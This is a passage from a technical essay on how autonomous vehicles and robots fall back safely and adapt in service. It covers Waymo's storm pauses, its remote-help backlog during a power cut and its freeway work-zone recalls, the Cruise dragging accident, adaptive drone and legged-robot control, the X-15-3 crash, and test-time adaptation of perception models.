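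The fleet-wide pause was a sound fallback but came too late. Pausing the fleet protects every car at once and does not depend on what any single car perceives, but it does little for cars already surrounded by flooded streets. Five days later, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, Waymo stopped Bay Area service in advance because of forecasts of heavy rain and coastal flooding, and gave no date for resuming (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Such a pause also cancels trips on streets that stay dry.

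### Remote help during a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a person at the company to confirm that it has interpreted the junction correctly. In a statement quoted by Cyprus Mail, Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests came in a "concentrated spike" and answers were slow. Cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights on and added to the congestion. Waymo halted the service and resumed it a day later.

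When one traffic light is broken, asking a person is a sensible precaution that takes little effort. The fallback failed because many cars sent requests at once, as in the storm example in the previous section. The queue keeps growing if requests arrive even slightly faster than the staff can handle them. Suppose ten people each answer a request in 30 seconds, or 20 a minute in total. At 15 requests a minute nobody waits long, but at 25 the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes. Each waiting car can also block others, which may then need help themselves.

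Waymo said it had set up the confirmation process in its early days and was now adapting it to a larger fleet of more than 2,500 cars. Its fix tells the cars about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the load on staff but also removes a human check when many junctions are chaotic. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal regulator who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, which could be much harder than the power cut because it might also damage roads and data links.

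Crowds can have a similar effect. Disabled Waymo cars probably contributed to the heavy congestion in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). California's updated rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, set standards for remote staff and provide for emergency zones that driverless cars may not enter and must leave. These zones are another fleet-wide limit, but public authorities set them instead of the company. A car waiting for remote help may not be able to comply.

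### When pulling over does the harm

The worst known failure of a fallback involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also struck her. The car stopped, then started moving again to pull over and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to clear the lane after one.

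The rule was reasonable, because a car that has been in a minor collision should usually get out of traffic. But pulling over requires the car to move, which was safe only if nobody was under or beside it. The software relied on its own mistaken assessment of the crash just when checking that assessment mattered most. When a car may have hit a person and can't tell where that person is, staying stopped is the safer minimal risk condition, even in a live lane.

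According to Cyprus Mail, regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations. None of the Waymo cases discussed here has had such a drastic result.

### Freeway work zones and a correction that did not hold

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Its cars drove into closed lanes in the spring of 2026 and, after a software update, again in the autumn. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of the spring incidents. The main sources for the later incidents in November are Kelety's Associated Press report, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

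| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned work zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software on all its driverless cars |
| 25 June | The cars begin to return to freeways; Phoenix passengers follow on 29 July |
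| 5 November | Three cars enter an active work zone on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways; Waymo stops freeway rides in every market |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall over closed freeway lanes, with the remedy still in development |

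In the spring, the fault may have been in detection, decision or both. Waymo wrote that the software had failed to recognise the work zones, "and/or" had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Some of the cars may therefore have detected the cones and driven between them to avoid something else. A monitor that checks only for an impending collision would not have raised an alert if the lane behind the cones was empty, but workers who believe the lane is closed could still step into the car's path. To catch this, engineers have to specify "do not enter a closed lane" as a separate safety property.

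The June software addressed both explanations. It recognized work zones better and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also slowed the car when it might already be inside one, and staff gained more ways to help such a car remotely. The company tested these changes before passengers returned. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) noted that the November incursion came "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", as quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

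The police incident, by contrast, involved a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on so that nobody overtakes. There are no cones or signs. Most people who have never seen one slow down because a police car is behaving strangely in front of them, but the Waymo car tried to get past.

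It is unclear how much the June software helped. The November recall lists eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on AutoSpies, a site for car enthusiasts. That is 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The rate per mile fell by only about 20% if the cars drove as many freeway miles in both periods, but by almost 80% if they drove four times as many in the autumn. Waymo has not published these mileages alongside the incidents, and the two recalls may define an incident differently.

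The repeated incidents led the DMV to find that Waymo's driverless cars posed an "imminent hazard" to public safety on freeways. The freeway ban stays until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo points out that the work-zone incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries.

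### Setting off again too soon

Two further recalls concern cars that stopped correctly but resumed too early. In one, a Waymo car stopped in May 2026 when signalled by one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at a junction. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car drove off and had a collision, according to AutoSpies's summary of the filing. Waymo finished updating the software to address this in early November.

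The other involves school buses, which drivers in the United States may not pass while the bus's red lights flash. Waymo admitted in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars stopped for the buses but sometimes set off before the lights had gone out. It had already updated the affected cars by the time of the report. In November 2026 federal investigators began to examine whether the update had worked, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations they are examining happened after the update.

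The previous section suggested that a vehicle should resume only with evidence that the cause of the alarm has gone. If an officer signals a car to stop and a lorry then hides the officer from view, the instruction still applies. The car therefore has to store its reason for stopping and treat the blocked view as missing information instead of a clear road.

### Reading the record against crash rates

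Outsiders do not know what the training data contained, so they cannot be sure which of these events fell outside it. Fog, glare and roadworks are common, and both companies have probably recorded a great deal of each. Waymo's car had also detected the flood. A rolling police roadblock or a traffic-light outage across a city is more likely to have been unfamiliar, though this is also a guess.

Recall reports also cover only failures. Any cars that detected deep water that spring and turned back would not appear in the filings, so nobody can calculate the monitor's miss rate from the recall. Companies rarely publish their successes. One did so for the 7,000 dark signals, but it left out the number of requests for help. For Tesla, even the count of failures is uncertain. The company told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labels had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency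 believes Tesla may have missed some as a result.

Waymo's crash rates, which account for distance driven, are good. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Some independent support comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, which found a crash rate in Phoenix 76% below that of human drivers, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. Its researchers caution that reporting rules differ for human drivers and automated vehicles, which makes the size of the gap uncertain. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though its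 crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

These numbers are strong evidence that Waymo's service as a whole causes fewer crashes than human drivers would, but much weaker evidence about how well its monitors work. The crash rate doesn't include cars that enter a work zone without hitting anyone or block a junction for half an hour. When Waymo suspends service in a storm, its record leaves out the most dangerous miles, while many people still drive through the rain. The pause improves safety, but it also makes the average crash rate a poor guide to how the cars behave in floods.

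Rare conditions also barely affect an overall crash rate, much as a rare road sign barely affects an overall test score. Suppose a robotaxi normally crashes 80% less often per mile than people do, but on flooded roads it crashes 100 times as often as people do on an average mile. If one mile in 100,000 is flooded, crashes on flooded roads add only 0.1% of the human crash rate, and the overall reduction falls from 80% to 79.9%.

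## Adapting a controller to changed physical conditions

A controller can correct itself in under a second after a physical change such as a gust of wind, a heavier load or a weak motor, whereas Waymo's engineers needed weeks to change how its cars respond to work zones. The controller predicts the movement that its commanded force should produce, and sensors measure the actual movement almost at once. The difference between the predicted and actual movement shows how much has changed, without anyone having to label data. This is why engineers understand adaptation best in control. Adapting a perception model, the subject of the next section, is much harder because a car has no sensor that reports a missed pedestrian.

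### Estimating an unknown force

Suppose a drone of mass m pushes with a commanded force u while an unknown force f, such as wind, also acts on it. Since m × acceleration = u + f, the drone can measure the unknown force as

y = m × acceleration − u.

This measurement is noisy and always slightly out of date. A model of the force can do better because it also predicts how the force changes when the drone tilts or speeds up. The usual model is a sum of features, each multiplied by a coefficient:

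f̂ = φ₁(x)a₁ + φ₂(x)a₂ + … + φₕ(x)aₕ

Here x is the drone's state, including its speed and tilt. Engineers fix the features φ before the flight, often by training a neural network, and only the coefficients a change in the air. The controller subtracts f̂ from the force it would otherwise command. After each measurement, it updates every coefficient in proportion to the error:

aⱼ ← aⱼ + γ φⱼ (y − f̂)

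where γ is the step size.

In an invented example, a 2-kilogram drone has one feature, which equals 1 when the drone flies level and 2 when it tilts and catches more wind. The true coefficient is 3 newtons, the estimate starts at 0 and γ is 0.2. At first the propellers push downwind with 1 newton and the drone accelerates downwind at 2 metres per second squared. The measured wind force is mass times acceleration minus the propeller force, or 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 newtons.

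| Update | Feature φ | Measured force y | Predicted force φa | Error | New coefficient a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 N | 0 N | 3.0 N | 0 + 0.2 × 1 × 3.0 = 0.60 N |
| 2 | 2 | 6.0 N | 1.2 N | 4.8 N | 0.60 + 0.2 × 2 × 4.8 = 2.52 N |
| 3 | 1 | 3.0 N | 2.52 N | 0.48 N | 2.52 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.48 = 2.62 N |

At 50 updates a second, three updates take 0.06 seconds. Each update multiplies the coefficient's error by 1 − γφ², where γ is the step size and φ varies with the drone's tilt. This factor is 0.8 in level flight and 0.2 when the drone tilts. If φ were 0, updates would not change the coefficient. If φ were 4, the factor would be −2.2, so every update would overshoot and increase the error. A large step size also makes the estimate more sensitive to measurement noise. Here, a measurement that is wrong by 1 newton moves the coefficient by 0.2 newtons in level flight and 0.4 when tilted.

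### Drones in wind and robots on rough ground

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, trained the features on 12 minutes of flight by a 2.6-kilogram drone, with two minutes in each of six constant winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. They simultaneously trained a second network to identify the wind from the features, and trained the network producing the features to prevent this. Information about the particular wind therefore had to go into the coefficients.

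Neural-Fly's update adds two terms to the basic rule. In simplified form, for one coefficient, it is

da/dt = γφ(y − φa) + γφs − λa

where s measures how far the drone has strayed from its planned motion and λ pulls the coefficient gently towards zero. The features and the update together took about 6.5 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card. O'Connell and colleagues did not adapt the whole network because that would be too slow on board and could produce unpredictable outputs.

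In the test, the drone flew a figure-of-eight course 2.5 metres wide in a wind tunnel. The table gives its average distance in centimetres from the planned path. The three columns on the right are for winds stronger than those in the training data.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, slow correction | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
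| INDI (estimates the force directly) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly with a constant feature | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Across the five winds, fast adaptation with a constant feature halved the conventional controller's average error, and using the learned features reduced the remaining error by about a third. Features trained on a different, lighter drone worked almost as well. Outdoors, with GPS and winds of up to 4.9 metres per second, the average error was 7.5 centimetres.

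Neural-Fly also flew the drone through a gate with about 10 centimetres of clearance, in winds averaging 3.1 metres per second. At 12.1 metres per second, the average error alone would have taken up most of that clearance. So an adaptive controller can remain stable far outside its training conditions and still be too inaccurate for the task.

Legged robots need a different method because the effect of mud or a loose stone is hard to write as one extra force. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, trained a 12-kilogram four-legged robot entirely in simulation, in two stages:

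1. A walking policy receives the robot's state and eight numbers z. A network computes z from 17 simulator settings, such as friction, payload and motor strength.
2. A second network learns to estimate z from the last half-second of movements and commands, because a real robot cannot read off the friction of the ground.

On the real robot, the second network updates z 10 times a second and the policy issues commands 100 times a second. The weights of both networks stay fixed. An earlier method that searched for similar numbers on a real robot needed four to eight minutes of walking in each new setting, and the robot could fall during that time.

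In simulation, payloads ranged from 0 to 6 kilograms, and the terrain was uneven but had no stairs or sinking ground. Outdoors, the robot never failed on sand, mud, tall grass or hiking trails. It walked down steps on a trail in 70% of attempts and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80%. Unlike Neural-Fly's coefficients, z cannot be checked against a measured value, so an engineer cannot easily tell when the estimate is wrong.

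### Newer tests on real machines

Later work adapts to larger and more varied changes, mostly on small drones in laboratories. *MAVEN* (2026) trained one policy in simulation to handle large changes in mass and a loss of thrust in one rotor, then flew it on a real quadcopter without further training. Losing rotor thrust is a harder test than wind because it also reduces the controller's ability to correct the drone's motion. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) updated a learned model of a quadcopter during flight. With 35% extra payload, the drone followed its path more closely than with a fixed model.

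*Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) reports errors for a very small drone under three disturbances. The root-mean-square error was 6.4 centimetres when the drone repeatedly passed 7 centimetres above a box, where air pushed down by the rotors bounces back. It was 8.8 centimetres in a wind that varied between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second, and 6.7 centimetres with a hanging load of a fifth of the drone's weight. The next-best controller or variant in each test was only 0.3 to 0.6 centimetres worse. The experimenters chose a small step size because real measurements are noisy, and this made the differences between variants smaller than in simulation.

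Another approach adjusts the settings of an ordinary controller, such as how strongly it reacts to a position error. *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025) did this on a one-sixth-scale car and on a quadcopter with a cardboard sail, flying in front of household fans that switched on or off every 12 seconds. In another test, the quadcopter carried a heavy weight, and the setting for height errors changed most, although that setting had hardly changed in the wind. The method therefore seems to have responded to the particular disturbance instead of making every reaction stronger.

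These experiments used different machines and disturbances, so their figures cannot be used to rank the methods. Adaptation can also slightly worsen performance when conditions have changed little. In *MetaTune*'s simulated flights (2026), adaptation helped in strong wind, but near normal conditions the fixed settings were already well matched, and changing them may have added small disturbances.

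### What a stability proof covers

A stability proof usually defines a quantity that grows with the errors and shows that it must fall whenever it is large. In the drone example, this quantity can be the squared error of the coefficient. Each update multiplies it by (1 − γφ²)², which is below 1 when γφ² is between 0 and 2. The error therefore shrinks towards zero if the wind force exactly equals the true coefficient times the feature and that coefficient stays constant.

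The features never fit real forces exactly. If they miss up to 0.5 newtons of the force in level flight, the estimated coefficient ends up within 0.5 newtons of the true value. If a strengthening wind raises the true coefficient by 0.1 newtons between updates, the estimate lags by about 0.5 newtons. The proof for Neural-Fly similarly shows that the drone's error shrinks exponentially until it is within a bound, which is larger when the features fit badly or the wind changes fast.

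An engineer needs to know the size of the bound on the drone's distance from its path, which depends on how badly the features fit in untested conditions. A proof that the drone stays within a metre of its path does not show that it can clear a gate with 10 centimetres to spare. The proof also applies only to a mathematical model of the drone, which may leave out sensor faults, computing delays or bending of the frame. O'Connell and colleagues measured a delay of 15 to 30 milliseconds from computing and communication alone.

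Several problems have kept many adaptive methods out of use on rockets. In *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, Orr and VanZwieten write that the stability analysis is often intractable for complex models or cannot be reconciled with established requirements, and that many methods do not suit a vehicle that bends in flight. When NASA assessed an adaptive addition to the flight control of its Space Launch System rocket, it used a stability proof, several other analyses, random simulations over a wide range of conditions, and deliberately severe test cases. Some of these analyses tested only whether the addition introduced new risk.

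### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. Its tail had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight and a strong effect a minute or two later. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96 to handle this change.

The MH-96 controller compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the rate the pilot had requested and moved the tail in proportion to the difference, by a factor called the gain. A high gain makes the aircraft follow commands closely, but too high a gain makes it oscillate. The MH-96 raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared and lowered it when the oscillation grew, so it needed no measurements of the air.

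NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the X-15 with the MH-96 adaptive controller as better than the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. It also describes a fault that had made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll and could turn no faster than 26 degrees per second, so a large pitch command could use all of that speed and leave none for roll. The saturated signals also hid the oscillation that the MH-96 relied on to adjust its gain, so it raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

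On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 to 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight from its records:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15-3 drops from its carrier aircraft |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports two malfunction lights |
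| 10:31:40 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre begins, and the nose starts to drift right |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the small steering rockets |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells him the flight is in good shape |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 drives the tail back and forth at its maximum rate |
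| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams, the pilot of X-15 Flight 3-65, died in the accident. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, examined how the interaction between the aircraft and the MH-96 might have led to the crash, and designed a replacement controller that allows for saturation. In their earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), they simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, entered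 a spin and developed the oscillation. With the replacement controller, it recovered from the same failure and completed the flight.

The 80% loss is an assumption, and unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one never left its spin. So the test shows that a saturation-aware controller can survive one plausible failure, but it does not support the conference paper's claim that such a controller would have made all the programme's flights, about 200, safe.

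Barshi and colleagues blame a combination of failures. Nobody had tested the experiment's motor in flight-like conditions, a cockpit instrument had two easily confused modes, and ground control did not abort the flight despite signs of trouble. They think Adams forgot to switch off the MH-96 adaptive controller when he took manual control, and that switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation. By their account, the controller's oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft after Adams had recovered from the spin, although the controller did not start the emergency.

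### Keeping adaptation within limits

The replacement controller protects itself mainly by learning only from errors that saturation did not cause. Suppose the drone in the earlier example commands 10 newtons downwind but its motors can deliver only 6. With 3 newtons of wind, the total force is 9 newtons. If the controller subtracts the commanded force, it estimates the wind as 9 − 10 = −1 newton, which has the wrong direction. If it subtracts the delivered force, it gets the correct 3 newtons. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) gives a stability guarantee for aircraft with hard limits on both the size of their control inputs and how fast those inputs can change. The limit on how fast inputs could change kept the X-15-3 from recovering.

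Engineers can also limit each coefficient and how far it may move in one update. If a faulty sensor reports 100 newtons of wind, the first update in the example would raise the coefficient to 20. A limit of 0.5 newtons per update would stop it at 0.5. The per-update limit also slows adaptation in normal operation. After the three updates in the table, the coefficient would have reached only 1.4 newtons instead of 2.62. A coefficient that stays at its limit is also a useful alarm, since conditions may have changed by more than the controller can handle.

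A limit on a controller's gain helps only if it suits the current conditions. The X-15-3's MH-96 controller had a maximum gain, but in the flights where the aircraft became uncontrollable, that maximum was far above the gain that was safe at the time.

Another design, L1 adaptive control, lets the estimate change quickly but filters the resulting command. *L1 adaptive control* (2011) describes this as separating the speed of adaptation from robustness. However, the filter adds delay, and in the strongest wind in the Neural-Fly tests, L1 was hardly better than the conventional controller.

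Adaptation also needs data that keep providing information about every coefficient, a requirement control engineers call persistent excitation. Suppose a drone has two features that both equal 1 in a hover, with true coefficients of 2 and 1 newtons. Estimates of 0 and 3 also predict the correct hover force of 3 newtons. If the drone then tilts and the first feature rises to 2, the true force is 5 newtons but the prediction is still 3. The drone could make small extra movements to tell the coefficients apart, but it would follow its path less accurately. Neural-Fly instead uses few features and pulls the coefficients towards zero, and its stability proof does not assume persistent excitation. A controller can also stop updating while its data carry little information.

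The X-15 had this problem too. Play in the control linkages absorbed small movements, so there was no oscillation to detect when the aircraft flew smoothly. The controller's gain therefore drifted upwards, and the controls shook once a larger movement took up the play.

A safety filter, such as the control barrier function described in the section on fallbacks, can widen its margin while the estimates are uncertain. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 40 mph needed 62 metres to stop when braking at 3 metres per second squared. If the car estimates its available braking as it drives and gets 3 give or take 0.2, the filter should assume 2.8 and allow 66 metres. If the road has just become wet and the estimate is 3 give or take 1.5, the filter should assume 1.5 and allow 116 metres. The car can learn little about its maximum grip from gentle braking, so the range must stay wide until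 it has better evidence. If the range is too narrow, the filter's guarantee no longer holds.

### Retraining while the verified controller is in charge

Adjusting a learned controller's coefficients is sometimes not enough, and the controller needs retraining. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) adds retraining to the Simplex design, in which a verified backup takes over before the learned controller can cause an unrecoverable state. While the backup is in charge, an adaptation module retrains the learned controller by reinforcement learning. The reward penalises actions from which the backup could not recover and favours recoverable actions that perform well. A reverse switch later returns control to the retrained controller.

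The new network does not need its own safety proof because the same switch still checks it. If retraining makes the network worse, the backup takes over more often, which reduces availability without reducing safety.

The module collects its training examples in shadow mode. At each step, the learned controller proposes an action and a simulation calculates its effect, while the real system follows the backup, so the learned controller's mistakes don't affect the real system. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) recommends training on the actions the backup takes, since this requires less computing and no simulation. It also keeps the examples from the original training and replaces them gradually, so the controller changes more steadily and retraining can begin almost at once.

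After a physical change, retraining the network in a simulation based on the old dynamics can teach it the wrong behavior for an icy road. The backup's actions provide real data, but they include few of the mistakes that the network must learn to avoid. The backup and switch also depend on assumptions about the dynamics that retraining the network does not update. If ice has halved the available braking, engineers must recompute the recoverable set or design the switch for weaker braking from the start.

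## Adapting perception models and failure monitors in service

No sensor detects when a perception model has missed a pedestrian, so a model that adapts in service needs another signal to learn from. The model's own predictions are available for every frame without human effort, but they may be wrong. An expert's corrections are far more reliable, but a person has to be available to give them. Operators can also often record whether a robot's run succeeded, even if nobody knows which movement went wrong.

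### Learning from the model's own predictions

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model during operation, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. The mildest form changes no learned weights. Many image networks rescale each internal feature x as

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's average and standard deviation over the training images, and γ and β are learned. The mild form replaces μ and σ with values from recent images. Suppose a feature that responds to edges averages 10 in clear weather with a standard deviation of 2, and a pedestrian's outline gives 14, two standard deviations above average. Fog then halves every value. The outline gives 7, which the old statistics turn into −1.5. With statistics from foggy images (average 5, standard deviation 1), it is 2 again.

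The new statistics are computed from a batch of images, often 64. A benchmark batch mixes many scenes, but a camera recording ten frames a second fills a batch with 6.4 seconds of one street. If the car is waiting behind a white lorry, the statistics mostly reflect the lorry's appearance.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjust γ and β, in whichever direction makes the predictions more confident. Their loss is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

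H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. They chose it because confident predictions on corrupted images were more often right. On small photographs with the strongest corruptions, the original network was wrong 67.2% of the time, new statistics alone reduced this to 42.6%, and Tent reduced it to 37.3%. But when a network trained on handwritten digits had to read photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

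A two-class example shows how Tent can reinforce a mistake. Let p be the probability that a shape is a pedestrian and not a shadow, and let ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose adaptation may change only a shift β that the detector adds to every ℓ. Reducing the entropy with step size η then means

β ← β + η ℓ p(1 − p).

Since ℓ is negative when p is below 50%, the update pushes each prediction further from 50%. Suppose the detector gives a real pedestrian in fog a probability of 30%, the next frames show only this person, and η is 1. The last column gives the probability for a nearer pedestrian whom the detector would have recognised before the updates.

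| Updates | Entropy | Pedestrian in fog | Nearer pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 30% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 26% | 77% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 13% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.21 | 6% | 35% |

Because all shapes share β, after ten updates the detector rejects the nearer pedestrian too. The loss still falls at every update, which makes adaptation appear to be working. If each batch had contained as many nearer pedestrians as foggy ones, the nearer ones would have raised β by 0.22 while the foggy ones lowered it by 0.18, and the detector would eventually have recognised both. Tent therefore depends on batches in which correct predictions outweigh wrong ones, and batches from a stretch of bad road may not meet this condition.

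### Adaptation over millions of images

Early tests of these methods were too short to show the eventual effects of such errors. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million photographs, each with two corruptions. One slowly fades while the other grows, much as fog might turn to rain. They chose the strengths so that an unadapted network's accuracy stays level throughout the stream, so a decline in an adapted network's accuracy comes from the adaptation and not from harder images. The table gives average accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

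| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA, which restores 0.1% of its weights at each step | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA, which penalises distance from the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb, which restores all the weights every 1,000 steps | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

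Tent ended far below the network that never adapted. Updating only the statistics remained useful, because each batch's statistics replace the last one's and errors can't build up. EATA also remained useful with this network, but with a vision transformer it fell below the unadapted model at medium difficulty (38.5% against 42.0%), while RDumb reached 50.2%.

RDumb works because the method it resets gains accuracy quickly and loses it slowly. On test corruptions, that method's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then fell more gradually, so it stays close to the peak for most of the 64,000 images between resets. A car's camera recording ten frames a second would take about 21 minutes to capture 12,500 frames, and many of them would be nearly identical. Press and colleagues also found that the network's weights keep growing during a collapse, but the growth became visible only after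 accuracy had been lost, so it can't serve as a warning.

Fixed resets have a cost of their own. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each one, and that a single interval is unlikely to suit every case. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when the model seems about to collapse. A collapsing model gives nearly every image the same few labels, so they average the outputs over a batch and compute

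C = Σ p̂_c log p̂_c

where p̂_c is the average prediction for class c. With two classes, C is −0.69 if the predictions are evenly split and −0.20 if 95% of the probability goes to one class. When C rises above its own running average, they restore the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels begins, and restore more layers the further C has risen.

On the hardest streams, this raised the accuracy of ROID, a 2024 method, from 12.5% to 22.2%, while resets at fixed intervals raised it to 15.4%. When the corruptions lasted for random lengths of time, fixed resets did not help ROID. Newer methods can also collapse. PALM and the combination of ROID and COME, both from 2025, ended at about 0.1% accuracy on the hardest streams, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes.

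C also rises when a car turns onto a motorway and only other cars are in view. Lim and colleagues argue that needless resets do little harm, and accuracy improved in a test where they made such resets more common. A reset is riskier for a car in fog, because it restores the model that performed poorly in it. The car should slow down until the model has adapted again.

### Tests on driving data

The streams above contain photographs of single objects. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, adapted networks that turn camera images into a planned path. Their loss adds a second term to the entropy:

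L = H + λ‖q̂ − q‖²

Here q̂ is the car's current position as the network predicted it one frame ago, q is the car's actual position, and λ sets the weight of this term. After each update, the method clips the changed values to keep them near a moving average of earlier ones. It then keeps the update only if the position error has fallen. On average it adjusts 0.11% of a network's parameters and takes 20 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre graphics card.

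The main tests added strong artificial noise to images from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. For a network called UniAD, the noise raised the average path error from 0.94 to 1.38 metres and the rate of collisions on the planned path from 0.29% to 0.95%. Adaptation reduced these to 1.25 metres and 0.72%. Across six networks, it reversed 36% of the loss in path accuracy and 30% of the increase in collisions.

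Fang and colleagues gave older methods the same loss and ran them on UniAD. Tent recovered 16% of the path accuracy and 11% of the collisions. A version of EATA recovered only 7% of the path accuracy but 33% of the collisions, almost as much as the new method's 35%. Using the position term and the safeguards without the entropy term made UniAD's paths more accurate but raised its collision rate above the level without adaptation. Removing the check on updates also led to slightly more collisions than no adaptation.

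These tests do not show whether the method would keep working over a long drive, because it restarts with every scene, and a nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds. The position check may also be weaker in service than in the recordings. A person drove the recorded car, so q records where a competent driver went, but a car in service follows its own plan. If the network plans to drift left in fog and the car drifts left, the predicted and actual positions agree, and the check may accept an update that preserves the mistake. Fang and colleagues present a simulated drive in which UniAD was in control and the adapted version avoided a sideswipe, but one drive is weak evidence about others.

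### Correcting the image instead of the model

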